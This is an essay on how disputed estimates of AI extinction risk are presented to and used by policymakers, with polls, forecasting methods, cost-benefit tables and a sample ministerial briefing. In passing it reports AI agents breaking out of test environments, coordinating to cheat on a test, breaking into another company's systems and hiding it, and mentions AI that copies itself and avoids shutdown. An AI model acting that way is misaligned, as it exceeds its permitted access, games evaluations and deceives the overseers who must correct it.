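The Harvard study compares its audience with respondents to two earlier polls. All three groups were asked whether the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a declaration to this effect in May 2023. In July 2023, YouGov found that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. At the 2026 event, 93% of the matched participants agreed before Soares spoke.

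These percentages measure support for a priority, but are easy to confuse with estimates of the risk. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 0.1% could agree with the statement because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 5% could disagree because they think nothing will help. Respondents did not have to give a number, however, so the question avoids the enormous gap between answers in percentages and answers in odds that appeared in the XPT's test of the public.

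Polls from 2026 show strong opposition to AI projects for more ordinary reasons than existential risk. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their area. A politician who wants to restrict the industry can find plenty of support among voters who don't know about estimates of existential risk.

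### What officials did with the figures

The clearest case of an official using a P(doom) is Lina Khan, who called her 15% optimistic. That figure sounds optimistic only when compared with higher estimates. It affected how she presented her opinion, but there is no sign that it changed any decision at the Federal Trade Commission.

Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of the events of September 2026, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Constantin reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

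Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence because, he said, "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He relied on who was giving the warning and gave no probability, though the size of the risk matters most for measures such as a ban. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act before the end of the month, according to a November 2026 article in Reason. Sanders had called for AI regulation before Coxon resigned, so the episode may have affected the timing of the bill more than his opinion.

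By early December, Congress also had three broader proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would also make developers liable for harm their models do to others through unintended actions. Lawmakers could support that liability rule after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without having a view on extinction risk.

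President Trump's changes of position are harder to explain. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) reported that Trump, asked whether he had concerns about AI, replied, "I don't have any." On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He met AI executives at the White House on 29 September and, the Washington Examiner reported, announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Lobbying is therefore at least as plausible a cause as Hubinger's 10% estimate, but the order of events does not prove either.

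Incidents have the best-documented effects. Huamani reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. Lichtenberg links the letter to the escape of two OpenAI models. All of this happened before Hubinger gave his figure. The same summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict data centres, when local opposition was already blocking projects worth billions of dollars.

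The number was also not new. Hinton, who had more scientific standing than Hubinger, had given 10–20% years earlier without causing a comparable reaction. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public anger about data centres, but that anger was already growing in February 2026, when Sharma's warning reached only about a million people. The Hugging Face break-in fits the timing better because it came between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Harford mentions the break-in as a possible reason, along with the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" in Hubinger's post. With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference.

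Governments have also taken extinction warnings seriously when the warnings included no probability. The 2023 declaration gave none, and *Big bang, low bar* describes discussions of existential risk that year in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament, before Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. However, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated, while accepting that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The committee wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

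## Ways to present a disputed estimate to policymakers

A senator can call for a ban on superintelligence without giving a probability, but an adviser weighing the risk against the cost of a policy will usually need one. The adviser must also summarize the experts' dispute in a few sentences. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests also telling officials how much of the uncertainty is plain ignorance. The table describes the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 in six ways, using figures from the XPT where a number is needed.

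| Form | What an official would read | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | The risk is 1.7%. | Alexander, as the clearest way to state an opinion |
| Range with named groups | The median superforecaster says 0.38% and the median AI expert says 3%. | Karger and colleagues |
| Likelihood and confidence | There is a remote chance of extinction. Analysts have low confidence in this judgment. | ODNI and the British government |
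| Conditional forecast | Superforecasters say 0.38%, or about 1.5% if very powerful AI arrives by 2070. | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Scenario | AI systems escape human control, and people cannot regain it. | Harford |
| Evidence and ignorance | There is a little evidence for extinction and a little against it, and nobody knows most of what matters. | Lohn |

### Numbers, ranges and ratings

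An official can put a single number directly into a cost-benefit calculation. But the 1.7% is the average of 0.38% and 3%, and neither group's median is close to it. An adviser who preferred the geometric mean would have written 1.1%. Officials also can't tell from a single number why someone produced it. Harford points out that people make predictions to start conversations, get attention or build a reputation, as well as to help with decisions. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true.

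Naming the groups shows officials that there is a dispute and who is on each side. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) did this when it reported a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. But this form hides disagreement within each group, which in the XPT was larger than the disagreement between groups. It also lets officials choose whichever group supports what they already wanted to do.

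A separate confidence rating helps an official only if it varies between forecasts. The Stimson Center's annual *Top 10 Global Risks*, written by forecasters with experience at the US National Intelligence Council, assigns "medium to high confidence" to every probability it lists. A reader therefore can't tell which of the ten forecasts has the weakest evidence.

Officials can use conditional forecasts to update the estimate as events unfold. LEAP's conditional forecasts cover the risk of catastrophe and also outcomes that can be observed much sooner, such as losses from cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

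This form doesn't show how likely each condition is. It may also leave out the condition that matters most to a government, its own policy. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe probably assume some such action.

### Scenarios without probabilities

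Scenarios describe what might happen and leave out how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues include four that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote about AI in 2030:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
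| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do a month of professional work | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

A government can use the four scenarios to check whether a plan would work in all of them. The OECD considers all four plausible, but many readers will assume that they are equally likely, or that the actual outcome will fall somewhere in the middle.

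Readers can't check the accuracy of the four scenarios, or learn how their writers tend to err, because the scenarios have no probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also published a numerical forecast, in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% on a set of FrontierMath problems by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, although the two figures may cover different parts of the test. Readers can see that these experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, and can adjust for that when they read the experts' next forecast.

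The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI: an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but normal technology, or the beginning of an autonomous power that people may fail to control. The federation gives no probabilities for these views, but it proposes questions that officials should ask about any policy, including what evidence would count for or against the risk and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. These questions are useful even to officials who already have a probability estimate.

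### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn explains the difference between chance and ignorance with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, of which one has a star and two are blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. There are several reasonable things to say about the chance of rolling a star:

- Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, or about 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
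- Two sides definitely have no star, so at most four could have one. That gives 4/6, or about 67%, which Lohn calls Plausibility.
- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star. If the hidden sides are similar, the probability is 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die's sides that you haven't seen. If you looked at the hidden sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

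Lohn suggests that experts on AI describe their opinions with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other measures follow from them:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Now suppose that two experts, Ada and Ben, both tell a minister that the probability of catastrophe is 25%. Ada's three numbers are [0.25, 0.75, 0] and Ben's are [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]:

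Ada: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

Ben: 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Ben | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Ada is like someone about to draw from an ordinary pack of cards, who knows that a quarter of them are hearts. Ben is like someone who has looked at four cards from an unfamiliar pack of a thousand and found one heart. Studying Ada's pack would teach the minister nothing, so the minister should decide on the basis of 25%. With Ben, it makes sense to turn over more cards if there is time, and to avoid expensive, irreversible steps. If both had said only "25%", the minister would have treated their advice the same way.

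The three numbers can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn takes the starting medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, 0.1% and 25%, which could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively. The two groups would then see the same evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, but Lohn expects from their arguments that the concerned group saw more evidence for a catastrophe and the sceptics saw more evidence against one.

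### Limits of Belief and Plausibility

Ben's 25% depends on a formula that leaves out his ignorance. Someone could just as well divide the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which gives:

0.001 + 0.996 / 2 = 0.499

Ben's probability under that rule is about 50%, while Ada's is still 25% because she has no ignorance to divide. The method therefore works best when the official sees all three numbers and nobody converts them back into one.

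Plausibility is also high for anything nobody has ruled out, so a person who knows nothing about a proposed disaster would have to call it 100% plausible, however strange it was. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead to more aggressive policy. An official could make the opposite mistake and conclude from Ben's Belief of 0.1% that the danger is tiny.

The numbers are still guesses, and Lohn calls both measures "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Forecasters have practised giving probabilities and can check their record, but few have practised using Belief and Plausibility. Lohn hopes people may find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right, as jurors sometimes do with witnesses.

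A harder problem appears when an adviser has to combine experts who disagree. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Neither says how much of the remainder is ignorance and how much is confidence that nothing will happen, so the adviser has to decide. The adviser must also choose a rule for combining them. Dempster's rule discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up what is left. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance. Both assume that the experts have independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently, and it gives a kind of average. Lohn works through several combinations:

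| What the adviser assumes about the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is all ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| It is all confidence in no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It is all confidence in no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| It is all confidence in no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
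| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two statements can give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats their confidence that nothing will happen as two separate pieces of evidence. That is a poor assumption for AI, where the experts mostly read the same papers and know each other.

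Dempster's rule can hide a dispute completely. If one expert is 99% certain of catastrophe and 1% certain that there will be none, and another holds the opposite opinion, their agreement is 0.99 × 0.01 for each outcome. The rule scales these amounts up to 50% for catastrophe and 50% against, leaving no ignorance. Yager's rule gives about 1% for each outcome and 98% ignorance, which describes what the official knows far better. Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange results and that none is always best.

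An adviser can avoid most of these problems by keeping the experts' estimates separate and adding only the two questions that Lohn recommends: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not? Answers in words are useful, and the adviser can put them beside each group's probability.

### When the dispute changes the decision

Officials do not always need to know who is right. Suppose that they value the loss from extinction at $8 × 10¹⁵, which is a million dollars for each of eight billion people, and that a policy would cut the risk by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If p is the risk without the policy, the policy is worth its cost when:

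0.1 × p × 8 × 10¹⁵ > cost

p > cost / (8 × 10¹⁴)

A policy that costs $10 billion breaks even at a risk of 0.00125%, or about 1 in 80,000, while one that costs $10 trillion breaks even at 1.25%.

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts would therefore agree about the cheaper policy, because 0.38% and 3% are both hundreds of times above the point where it breaks even. They would disagree about the $10 trillion policy. The formula also gives the most that each estimate can justify spending on a policy of this kind:

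| Risk of extinction | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | $800 million |
| 0.38% | $3 trillion |
| 3% | $24 trillion |

Choosing one median over the other changes the decision only for policies that cost between $3 trillion and $24 trillion. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject even the $10 billion policy.

(Breaking even is a low bar when the loss is so large. A thousand policies that each cost $10 billion would cost $10 trillion together, so a government would still have to choose the best of them and compare them with spending on other dangers.)

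All of this depends on assumptions that nobody can measure well. The next table changes them one at a time:

| Assumption | $10 billion policy breaks even at | $10 trillion policy breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.00125% | 1.25% |
| Each life is worth $10 million | 0.000125% | 0.125% |
| The policy cuts the risk by only a hundredth | 0.0125% | 12.5% |
| The disaster kills a tenth of humanity | 0.0125% | 12.5% |
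| Extinction would come in 2100, and officials discount future losses by 3% a year | 0.011% | 11% |
| The policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth | 0.00625% | 6.25% |
| The chances of cutting and raising it are equal | Never | Never |

The cheaper policy is still worthwhile under every change except the last. The break-even risk for the more expensive policy ranges from 0.125% to 12.5%, so two officials who accept the same risk estimate could still disagree about the policy because they value lives differently. Counting future generations would lower the thresholds, and counting the benefits of AI that a policy might delay would raise them.

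The chance that a policy backfires deserves more attention than it usually gets. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures. For example, a strict rule in one country might move AI development to a place with weaker safeguards. If a policy is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, a higher estimate of the risk is a reason to reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions probably do raise the risk. Whether they are right should matter to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, and much more to someone who puts it at 20%. For many policies, evidence about whether they work would help an official more than a better estimate of the danger.

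### Policies that hold up across estimates

A policy is easiest to defend when it would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were zero. Suppose a programme to protect hospitals, banks and power companies from hackers costs $10 billion and prevents a quarter of the cybercrime losses that LEAP's experts expect in 2031. It would save $11.5 billion that year if AI progress is slow and $17.5 billion if it is rapid, in addition to any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe.

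The Federation of American Scientists lists some measures that people with very different views of AI could support: better testing of AI systems, more openness about what they can do, and government staff who can judge the claims of developers and critics. These measures are fairly cheap and produce evidence that could narrow the dispute. The federation drew on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, helped to fund the work, so the federation's idea of common ground may favour the views of people who already worry about AI.

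The federation's longer list of recommendations includes delaying or restricting access to AI abilities that help attackers more than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to many restrictions of that kind.

Governments can also prepare an expensive measure without imposing it. Planning an emergency limit on the training of new AI models might cost millions or billions, while imposing it might cost trillions. The superforecasters' and experts' estimates both justify the planning. Governments could agree in advance what evidence would trigger the limit, such as an independent finding that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. This approach fails if the evidence arrives too late, so officials should ask the federation's question, "What would we do if we are wrong?", about the trigger as well as the policy.

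### How official reports handle the problem

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to review it. Bengio and colleagues give no probability that humans will lose control of AI. They write that some experts find this implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and call it a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They then examine what AI systems would need for it to happen, which is certain abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and access to important systems.

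This is more useful to an official than a bare P(doom), because it shows which facts to watch. But "some" and "others" could mean one dissenter in a hundred or an even split, and an official can't tell whether "likely enough" means 0.1% or 20%. The same team published probabilities for progress in mathematics and AI research, so it has no general policy of omitting them. It may have left out a figure here because contributors could not have agreed on one. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan and Hinton were both senior advisers. The team could still have reported the XPT's medians for named groups without anyone having to endorse them.

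An official who read the February report in August would also have had an outdated picture of what AI agents could do. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, when agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were spending days on a coordinated attempt to cheat on a test.

A second international panel must document where scientists agree and disagree. The summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability for such outcomes and does not state how many panel members think them likely. It is more exact about the evidence, stating that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The panel's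 first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so the panel has time to add the range of expert opinion.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a more detailed security assessment, expresses likelihood in numbers. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it covers 95 risks and puts each in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. A pandemic from an unknown disease, for example, has a 5–25% likelihood and the highest score for impact. Panels of outside experts challenge the assessments.

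These bands could express part of the dispute about AI. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, which falls in the lowest band, and at 1% if progress is rapid, which falls on the border between the second and third bands.

However, the register does not rate AI in this way. The UK government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that does harm gradually, and covers it separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that it had limited the register's assessment to sudden events so that emergency planners could use it more easily. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, objected that AI can also cause sudden harm, for instance by making accidents and cyberattacks worse. The register's 2026 edition partly addresses this by considering how AI could make cyberattacks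 faster and easier.

Losing control of an AI system would probably be sudden, so it does not fit well with slow problems like climate change. Two ministers have discussed it in written answers to Parliament, both titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Jarvis (2026) said that a different government register, which covers only AI, includes loss-of-control scenarios. Narayan (2026) said that many experts take the possibility seriously. Neither minister gave a likelihood in these answers.

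Moving AI to the government's main register would not settle whether the risk of extinction is above one percent. The register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, which is the worst plausible version after officials remove highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill. An AI entry would probably also describe a disaster short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that disables hospitals for weeks. Officials could prepare for that without agreeing on the chance of extinction, but they would still need another way to decide on policies justified only by the extremes.

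### A model briefing

The briefing below combines several of the forms. It defines the outcome before giving a number, keeps the groups separate, and uses Lohn's two questions without asking anyone for a Belief or a Plausibility. Its main estimates are for a global catastrophe, which the most recent expert survey covered, and it reports extinction separately to avoid confusion.

> **Catastrophe caused by AI: briefing for ministers, December 2026**
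>
> This briefing covers the risk that, before the end of 2050, AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey in May and June 2026 put the risk at 2%, or at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. Four AI models gave estimates of 1.5% to 7.5% in September. On human extinction from AI by 2100, the median superforecaster in 2022 said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%, with individual answers from zero to near certainty. All these figures are judgments, because there are no past cases and no trusted theory. They may be too low, because forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, or too high, because worried people may be more likely to become experts on AI risk. One piece of evidence for the risk is that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together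 to break into another company's systems and tried to hide it. But they did this to get a better test score, and the incident did not show that AI could kill on this scale or keep running while people tried to stop it. If a measure cuts the risk by a tenth and each life is worth $1 million, a cost of $10 billion is justified at 1%, 2% or 5%, while a cost of $1 trillion is justified at 2% but not at 1%. Neither is justified if the measure is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. Worried experts would lower their estimates if researchers agreed on a way to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and sceptics would pay more attention to AI systems that seek power in the real world. We will update this briefing after the next survey, or sooner if either happens.
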